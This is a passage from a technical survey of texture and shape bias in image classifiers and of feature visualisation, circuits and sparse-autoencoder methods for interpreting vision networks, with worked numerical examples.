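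Part of the shortfall may come from the test, because the labels can overlap (a woven basket can also be striped) and a classifier trained on them might find distinctions that the clustering missed. But the clustering used the plain distance between Gram matrices, which is also what the style loss measures. Two images can therefore be close by that distance even though people would describe them with different words.

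De Paolis and colleagues also checked whether networks that resemble the brain more closely do better with textures. They measured resemblance with Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that compare networks with recordings from the primate visual system and with human behaviour in object recognition. The seven correlations they calculated, for overall scores and for separate brain areas, were all slightly negative, between −0.26 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant. With only 12 networks, a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link, though a strong positive one looks unlikely.

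In July 2026 some of the same researchers compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026). They made three synthetic versions of each of a set of texture photographs, using the Gram matrix method, Portilla and Simoncelli's method, and a simpler model that produces patterns of black and white squares. They showed 51 people three images at a time for a fifth of a second, two of one type and one of another, and asked which was the odd one out. People easily picked out the black and white patterns, but found it harder to tell the other two kinds of synthetic texture from each other and from the photographs.

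De Paolis and colleagues measured how similarly each network represented each pair of texture types by checking whether images that were neighbours in one type had neighbouring counterparts in the other. This similarity correlated strongly with how hard people found it to tell the types apart in all three transformers: CLIP, DINO-v2 (which learned from images without labels) and iGPT (which learned to generate images). VGG-19 had no significant correlation, and its representations of the different types were almost unrelated.

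De Paolis and colleagues think the architecture is the likely reason, because the transformers share a mechanism for relating distant parts of an image but had different training objectives. They acknowledge that one convolutional network is a small sample, and the correlations rest on only six pairs of texture types. Training could also explain the result, because VGG-19 was the only one of the four networks trained to predict ImageNet's class labels. The researchers also averaged the transformers' activations over all positions in the image. If they did not do the same for VGG-19, its activations for a texture and a rearranged copy would look unrelated for that reason alone. Averaging VGG-19's activations in the same way and adding a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels would help decide between these explanations.

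## Stylised images as a test of texture bias

Gatys and colleagues had identified objects almost as well from Gram matrices as VGG-19 did from whole photographs. This left open whether a convolutional neural network (CNN) relies on texture when it labels a picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with style transfer in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They gave an object of one class the texture of another and recorded which of the two classes people and networks named.

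### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Man-made objects often have no typical surface, so their texture images showed many copies of the object, such as a mass of bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

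They then ran the original, slow version of style transfer, taking the content from an object photograph and the style from a texture image. This gave 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. For the analysis, they left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same images, with their 1,000 classes grouped into the same 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that named either the shape or the texture category:

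shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When the researchers gave a picture of a tabby cat the texture of elephant skin, for example, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three guesses was a cat. The researchers told another ten people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. A similar network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had much the same texture bias as one trained on ImageNet.

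The team had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But these look very unlike the training photographs, and that alone might explain the networks' poorer performance. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs and still contain both shape and texture cues.

This is stronger evidence than the Gram matrix classifier, because here changing the texture statistics changed the network's answer. However, "texture" in this test means whatever the style loss transfers. The deepest style layer responds to patches about 70% as wide as these images, so a transferred texture can include a whole bottle or an eye. An answer that matches the texture therefore doesn't prove that the network relied on fine surface patterns.

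### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

ImageNet itself might encourage networks to use texture. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The style provides no information about the class, while the object's overall shape mostly survives. They used AdaIN, partly because the slow method would have taken too long. Using AdaIN also meant that the training and test images came from different stylisation methods, so a network could not do well just by learning the quirks of one method.

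Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. To check that the dataset had removed local clues, the team also trained BagNets, modified ResNets that can only use small patches of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 92.9% on ImageNet and 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. Small patches are evidently enough to identify many ImageNet photographs, so training on them puts little pressure on a network to learn overall shape.

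The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% accuracy on stylised pictures, while the one trained on stylised pictures reached 82.6% on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shape-based features generalise well. But they started the stylised training from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the second network had learned from both kinds of picture.

The paper's full title adds that more shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness". The team compared four ways of training ResNet-50. Detection means drawing boxes around objects in a separate set of photographs. Corruption error summarises mistakes on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow.

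| Training images | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Adding stylised pictures clearly helped, but the figures don't show that shape bias was the reason. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, yet it had the lowest accuracy and a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network on noise but much worse on some kinds of blur. The gains from combined training could also come from the greater variety of pictures.

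### Objections to the forced choice

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to three features of the experiment. First, the transferred textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it for a network to detect. Third, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

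Good evidence supports the second objection. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and retested 86 networks. Shape bias rose consistently, and for ordinary networks it rose about as much as stylised training would have raised it. Changing only the test pictures can therefore look like a large change in what a network has learned. The effect of the icons is harder to assess because Geirhos and colleagues also used them in their control experiments, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

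Stylisation can also damage one cue more than the other. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a keyboard that is unrecognisable once it has elephant texture. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Convolutional networks, by contrast, had more difficulty with shape. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options, they classified the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

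People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was, and networks may have chosen the texture because they couldn't make out the shape. People and networks would still differ, but in which cue they can recognise rather than which they prefer when both are clear.

The formula for shape bias doesn't capture this distinction. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's score can rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

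Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with 6,000 pictures that each isolate one cue. They used ten classes, such as hourglass, to test shape and ten others, such as brain coral, to test texture. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the correct class's rank among the network's guesses, so a correct second guess scores 1/2. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

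The lower figure partly reflects how the team chose the pictures. They selected classes with shapes or textures that both people and networks could recognise, and tried to balance the two cues. A network with no strong preference on these pictures might still favour texture in ordinary photographs, where the cues may not be equally clear.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the choice between cues with a different question, which is how much accuracy a network loses without each one. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

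- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and picked its category from a grid of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

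| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
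| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and nearly three quarters when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They also find that better training greatly reduced this reliance in the same architecture, so it is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

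The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network's performance more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue, not remove it, and that the edges between shuffled pieces may confuse a network.

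Comparisons within a column avoid the first problem, and they partly support the older view. With texture reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so this network depended on texture more than people did. The network also kept 83% of its accuracy when the overall shape was broken up, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' claim that networks rely on local patterns instead of global shape.

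Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues call a region a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, even if it consists of many small objects, each with its own shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as fine or repetitive surface detail and count the form of a part as local shape. An eye or a wheel could count as texture in the first study and as shape in the second. Both studies are compatible with a network that responds to such parts but is not very sensitive to their arrangement. Such a network would also be consistent with the fooling images and DeepDream's scattered eyes.

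Kim and colleagues agree that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture. But they argue that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture and still use ratios, which have the weakness described above.

The balance also depends on the training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, reducing texture hurt its performance much more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. With medical images, the loss of colour generally mattered more. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues, who attributed the texture bias to ImageNet rather than to the networks' design.

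### Testing the arrangement of parts

Doshi and colleagues developed a test that networks cannot pass using texture alone. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently, so that one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. Guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed less than 2% of the time.

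ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of pairs and an ordinary vision transformer on 23.6%. SigLIP, which uses a transformer of the same size and has about the same ImageNet accuracy, succeeded on 77.8%, so the architecture alone was evidently not enough. The best networks came close to human performance, and all of them had learned either from images without labels or from images with text.

Training on stylised images raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on this score. A network can learn to ignore texture without learning how parts fit together, so the stylised ResNet-50's 81% shape bias probably overstates how closely its use of shape resembles a person's.

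### Shape bias in newer models

Most newer models have narrowed the gap with people on the original cue-conflict images but not closed it. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Different instructions could move it only between about 49% and 72%. The models included GPT-4V and the first Gemini Pro Vision, so these figures do not describe the models of 2026.

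Learning from language seems to explain part of the increase. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. CLIP was also the closest network to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. But language isn't necessary, because DINOv2 learned from images alone and did well on the rearranged animals. Using their own pictures, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all three versions of DINOv2 they tested and in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The original cue-conflict images had shown no clear preference across the OpenCLIP models.

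Gavrikov and colleagues knew of only one kind of model that reached human levels of shape bias, classifiers built from image generators. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, have since brought a ResNet-50 close to that level. They trained it on pictures that were at first blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, then gradually improved them to match human vision from birth to age 25. The most shape-biased version reached 90% on a dataset of 1.5 million images, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Another version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%). Limited contrast had the largest effect. In a separate comparison, it raised shape bias to 73% by itself, whereas blur alone raised it only to 41%.

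Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, together form the outline of an object. Their network identified the hidden object in 36.2% of cases, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures. GPT-4o scored 15.2%, but the prompt printed in the paper specified only that the answer should be an ImageNet class, so naming something in the scene was also a reasonable answer.

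The closest evidence for current vision-language models comes from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which used images that combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. The models, which included recent versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, did so at most 61.0% of the time. These images only approximately test shape against texture, because the fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

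Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to change the preference in two of these models. Optimised instructions to attend to the coarse structure raised the share of coarse answers only to 63–68%. Next they kept the models' weights fixed and trained a few extra inputs, which the image network processed along with the picture. These inputs raised the share to about 99%, so the models could identify the coarse object even though they had often chosen the other one.

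## From DeepDream to feature visualisation and circuits

Cue-conflict images test which cues a whole network relies on, and a DeepDream picture mixes the responses of a whole layer. Neither shows which units respond to fur and which to wheels, for instance. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a separate picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Its layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4a, and the layer that DeepDream strengthens by default is called mixed4c in this scheme.

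### From a layer to a unit

The method is still gradient ascent on an image, but with a different objective. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) at three positions. The neuron objective is the activation of one channel at one position, such as the 2 in the first channel. The channel objective is the sum of one channel's activations over all positions, which is 3 for the first channel. DeepDream's layer objective is the sum of the squares of all six activations, which is 7. For an image of a class, the objective is the class score.

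Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their pictures, which rewards a pattern wherever it occurs. A picture full of eyes may therefore come from a unit that responds to a single eye. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, parts of objects and whole objects.

### Priors from weak to strong

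The article orders image priors by how closely they tie the picture to real photographs. Plain ascent has no such tie and produces noise. At the other extreme, one can search a dataset for the photographs that most activate the unit, but this brings back the problem of the bird and the branch. Three families of methods lie in between.

The weakest are frequency penalties, which include blurring and the total variation penalty. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and a blur shrinks the fine ones most. For two pixels, the coarse part is their average and the fine part is half their difference. The blur used earlier, which replaces each pixel with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of its neighbour, keeps the average the same and halves the difference. But real edges are also made of fine waves, so these penalties weaken edges along with noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths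 an image but preserves its edges, helps slightly.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so a pattern keeps growing only if it still activates the unit after such changes. DeepDream's jitter is one example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These transformations may also remove details that the unit detects only at an exact size or angle.

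Learned priors are the strongest of the three. One kind uses an image generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The ascent changes those numbers instead of the pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results, but the generator can fill in details, as a trained inverter does. If a unit responds only to beaks, the generator will probably draw the rest of the bird too.

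### Another path to the same optimum

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also ran the ascent in different coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but the Fourier transform replaces the pixels with the strengths of waves, which are uncorrelated if neighbouring pixels are related in the same way all over the image. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, which slows the ascent along the high ones. They also measured how colours correlate in the training photographs and removed that correlation.

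The new coordinates describe the same images, and each image still gives the unit the same activation. The best image is therefore the same as before, but the direction of steepest ascent is different. The two-pixel unit shows this. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5, ascent on the pixels went in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, −1). Now write the pixels as

x₁ = 2a + b, x₂ = 2a − b

so that a controls the overall brightness and b the contrast. The objective becomes 2a + 3b − 4a² − b², with the gradient (2 − 8a, 3 − 2b). With the same step size of 0.1, the first step gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, which is the image (0.7, 0.1). The second gives (1.02, −0.06). Both pixels brighten at first, and the contrast catches up later. The gradient is zero at a = 0.25 and b = 1.5, which is again the image (2, −1).

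This unit has only one optimum, so the path does not affect the result. A deep network has many local maxima, and different paths can lead to different ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their coordinates only sped up the search or also acted as a prior. Ordinary ascent kept improving when they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was just slow. But with every other prior switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the fine-grained noise.

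### Fur, cats and cars

One picture shows only one way to activate a unit. The picture for unit 143 of mixed4a had two eyes and edges that curved downwards, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. To check such readings, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several images of a unit together and added a diversity term to the objective:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

G_a is the Gram matrix of image a, written as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. This term makes the Gram matrices less similar, whereas style transfer makes them more similar.

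The Gram lists of the two small sets of feature maps compared earlier, (5, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 2, 2), have a cosine similarity of 27/√(37 × 21), or about 0.97, so the term would count them as nearly the same. Moving a pattern to another part of the image wouldn't lower the similarity, because a Gram matrix doesn't record position. The similarity falls only if the images contain different features, or the same features in different proportions.

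Some of the varied images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had fur in common. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The check with photographs matters because the diversity term sometimes adds unrelated details, including eyes, to the images. An eye in one of the varied images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. If an image without eyes still activates the unit strongly, that is better evidence that the unit doesn't need them.

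The varied images for unit 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, with no common element. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to this unit in *Zoom In* and described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature, but the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. They call such units polysemantic.

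The 2017 article had already suggested an alternative to visualising polysemantic units, which was to visualise directions, or weighted combinations of a layer's units. For example, adding a unit for black and white to a unit for mosaics gave a black and white mosaic. Random directions often produced interpretable pictures too, though less often than single units did. But the researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

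### Activation atlases

One answer is to use the combinations of activations that photographs produce. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each. A program called UMAP arranged these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and made a synthetic image for each average.

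The usual objective for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the image's list of activations. If v is (1, 1), both (4, 0) and (2, 2) score 4, although only (2, 2) points in the same direction as v. The researchers therefore also multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity. Multiplying by the cosine similarity once lowers the score of (4, 0) to 2.8 and leaves that of (2, 2) at 4.

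The atlas for mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water below them. Other regions show text, fruit and people. The region for people supports labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". People rarely appear in DeepDream's pictures from this layer, but the atlas shows that the layer responds to them.

An atlas can also show how features combine. In mixed4d, separate regions for windows, cranes and water all support the label "fireboat". The window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network has to rely on the water and crane regions to distinguish the two.

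An atlas is built from sampled photographs, so it can't show how the network responds to things those photographs don't contain. It also reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. The researchers could trace a smooth path from water through beaches to cliffs, but they didn't know what that path looked like in the original space.

### Curve detectors and the other evidence

Olah and Cammarata's team instead studied a few units in great detail and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features, which correspond to directions. The second is that the weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of the network whose algorithm a person can work out. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, although the team had only anecdotal evidence for this.

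Their main example is a family of units in mixed3b that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Activation maximisation always produced curves for these units, even with a diversity term. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues regard it as evidence that curves cause the response. They list six other kinds of evidence:

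- Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
- Drawings allow a controlled test, because the researchers can vary the angle, radius and colour separately.
- When they rotate a photograph, the response of one curve detector fades and that of its neighbour rises.
- The incoming weights form an arc. At each point along the curve, the unit receives positive weights from simpler detectors of curves at a similar angle, and negative weights from detectors of opposite curves.
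- Units in later layers use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.
- A person who understands the algorithm can set the weights by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), units built in this way responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's own units do.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses more than the synthetic image because that image shows only what activates a unit most, and the unit might respond to something quite different when it is less active. The paper examines unit 379 of mixed3b, which is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so photographs alone might have suggested a clock detector.

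Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The images that strongly activated the unit almost always showed curves, but across all activation levels, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its total activation. The team attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. When they visualised which earlier units had contributed, they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images. This supports their explanation, but the remaining 45% is a large share, and one person did all the labelling.

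The drawings gave clearer results. A simple curve could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and the curve's colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The unit therefore detects curves well but is easily disturbed by small changes, and its synthetic image shows only the curve, not this sensitivity.

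Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors but spent months. They write that they had understood the basics at first glance from the synthetic images and photographs. These two kinds of evidence may often be enough for a quick catalogue of units. The other tests matter more when a researcher wants to rule out a second, rarer function.

### Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

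Olah and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to suggest where polysemantic units come from. In mixed4c, they found a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a unit of its own. The researchers call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

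Suppose a layer has only two units but stores three features, with dog as (1, 0), bird as (0, 1) and car as (0.7, 0.7). Both units are polysemantic, because each responds to cars and to one kind of animal. A later layer can still tell the three apart if only one is present. But if a dog and a bird appear together, the activations are (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

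It also makes circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate features. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction and f_i measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the f_i, so that only a few features are active at once. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean 0.7 of a dog plus 0.7 of a bird, with a penalty of 1.4, or one car, with a penalty of 1. The autoencoder chooses the car. It would also choose the car for (1, 1), with a penalty of about 1.4 against 2, and so misread a photograph of a dog with a bird.

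In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. To interpret each feature, Gorton looked at its synthetic image and at photographs that activated it at ten different levels. The known curve detectors had left gaps at some angles, and the autoencoder's features filled several of them.

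Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. But a stronger penalty tends to make the reconstruction less accurate, so this doesn't prove that the network itself uses two separate features. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents its results as examples, without a systematic count.

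InceptionV1 processes a layer's input in parallel branches with different filter sizes. To save computing time, Gorton first trained the autoencoders on single branches of mixed3a and mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later tests showed that many features spread across branches, so even these directions were incomplete. Bozoukov (2025) extended the search to mixed4a through mixed4e in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* and reported that some branches specialise.

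### Pictures from deeper networks

By the early 2020s, the main difficulty was that the Fourier method worked poorly on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made class images for a vision transformer and found that they had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

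Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright and dark bands fall. The MACO method fixes each magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

Fixing the magnitudes changes the optimum, unlike the earlier change of coordinates. Suppose two-pixel photographs have an average brightness of 0.5, and each pixel differs from it by 0.2. The only allowed images are then (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The edge detector 2x₁ − x₂ still responds more strongly to the first, as it should, but gradient ascent can no longer reach the stronger contrast that would activate it more.

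Other classifiers recognised MACO's pictures more often than those made with the Fourier method. VGG-16 gave the intended label to 90% of MACO's pictures made from a ResNet and 20% of the Fourier ones. For pictures made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. People also predicted a unit's response better with MACO's pictures.

In a test on another transformer, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops, its noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas. The average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic picture need not explain the network, and that revealing an unwanted feature might require an image unlike any photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that when the ascent started from a photograph and kept the photograph's magnitudes, MACO's results on InceptionV1 were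 slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier method's.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the new image a distribution of activations similar to that of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. The references can be, for example, random pictures of a class or the patches that activate a unit most. The technique comes from style transfer. If a channel has activations of (3, 1, 2) in the new image and (10, 30, 20) in the reference, the program sorts both lists and sets the target to (30, 10, 20), which keeps the order of strength across positions but uses the reference's values. This matches all the values in a channel, which matching Gram matrices does not guarantee.

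For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by how much it contributed to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a beak detector might include grass, because many birds in the photographs stand on it. Their pictures repeat patterns less and are easier to read than MACO's. But the photographs supply much of the content, so the method is close to dataset search in the 2017 ordering. It also depends on the weighting to exclude things that only appear alongside the feature.

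*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes hand-designed priors as a possible source of outside bias. It proposes another method, EnergyDPS, for visualising units inside a network.

### Transformers, concepts and autoencoder features

Activation maximisation is now used beyond single units of convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to a vision transformer, making images for the hidden dimensions of its early layers as well as for its classes. The images for the first two layers showed dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were more complex and extended across the whole image.

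Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts human brain activity from a transformer's activations. The resulting pictures grew in scale and complexity from one region to the next along the brain's visual pathway, as neuroscientists would expect. Pictures optimised for a region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret these pictures as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical faces.

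The target can also be a direction that a researcher has trained to represent a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a ResNet-50's activations whether a photograph contained each of 148 concepts, such as a car or a horse. The synthetic image for the "car" direction also showed road and vegetation, so the probe had evidently learned the usual surroundings of cars as well as cars.

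The probe's accuracy would not have revealed this. For each concept, the researchers trained a second probe using only images that the first had wrongly accepted, so none of its training images contained the concept. These second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the second probe's direction from the first probe's, road and vegetation became much less prominent in the picture for "car". The synthetic image was useful here because it could reveal a mismatch between the direction and the researchers' label for it.

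Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. For *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik trained one on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18 that distinguished ten classes. The synthetic image for one feature had the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik then tested features by editing the network's weights. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. This is stronger evidence of what a feature represents than a picture, though one would expect many features to correspond to classes in a layer so close to the output of a ten-class network.

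Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, compared single units with autoencoder features. They picked the six units or six features that contributed most to a decision and used MACO to make an image that activated all six. A vision transformer assigned the original class to only 11% of the images made from its own units, but to 99% of those made from autoencoder features. For a ResNet-50, the figure fell from 92% with units to 83% with autoencoder features.

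This suggests that single units are poor targets in transformers, at least in the layer tested, and fairly good ones in that convolutional network. But the test measures only whether the network recognises the image. Noise can also get a high class score, so 99% doesn't mean that a person would understand the pictures.

### The link to language models

Gorton describes the work on InceptionV1 as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network's parts compute its answers. Polysemantic units had been the project's main obstacle. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from language models, and Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, where the problem had first held up the study of circuits. *IRIS* (2026) also reports that researchers established these tools on language models before adapting them to vision transformers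 and CLIP.

Research on language models thus shares both the problem of polysemantic units and the hypothesis of superposition with the earlier work on vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses that hypothesis to explain why most neurons in modern transformers respond to unrelated things, although some neurons in the same layers have a single meaning. The autoencoders have a different origin, as a variant of dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field applied to models of the visual cortex in 1997, long before DeepDream.

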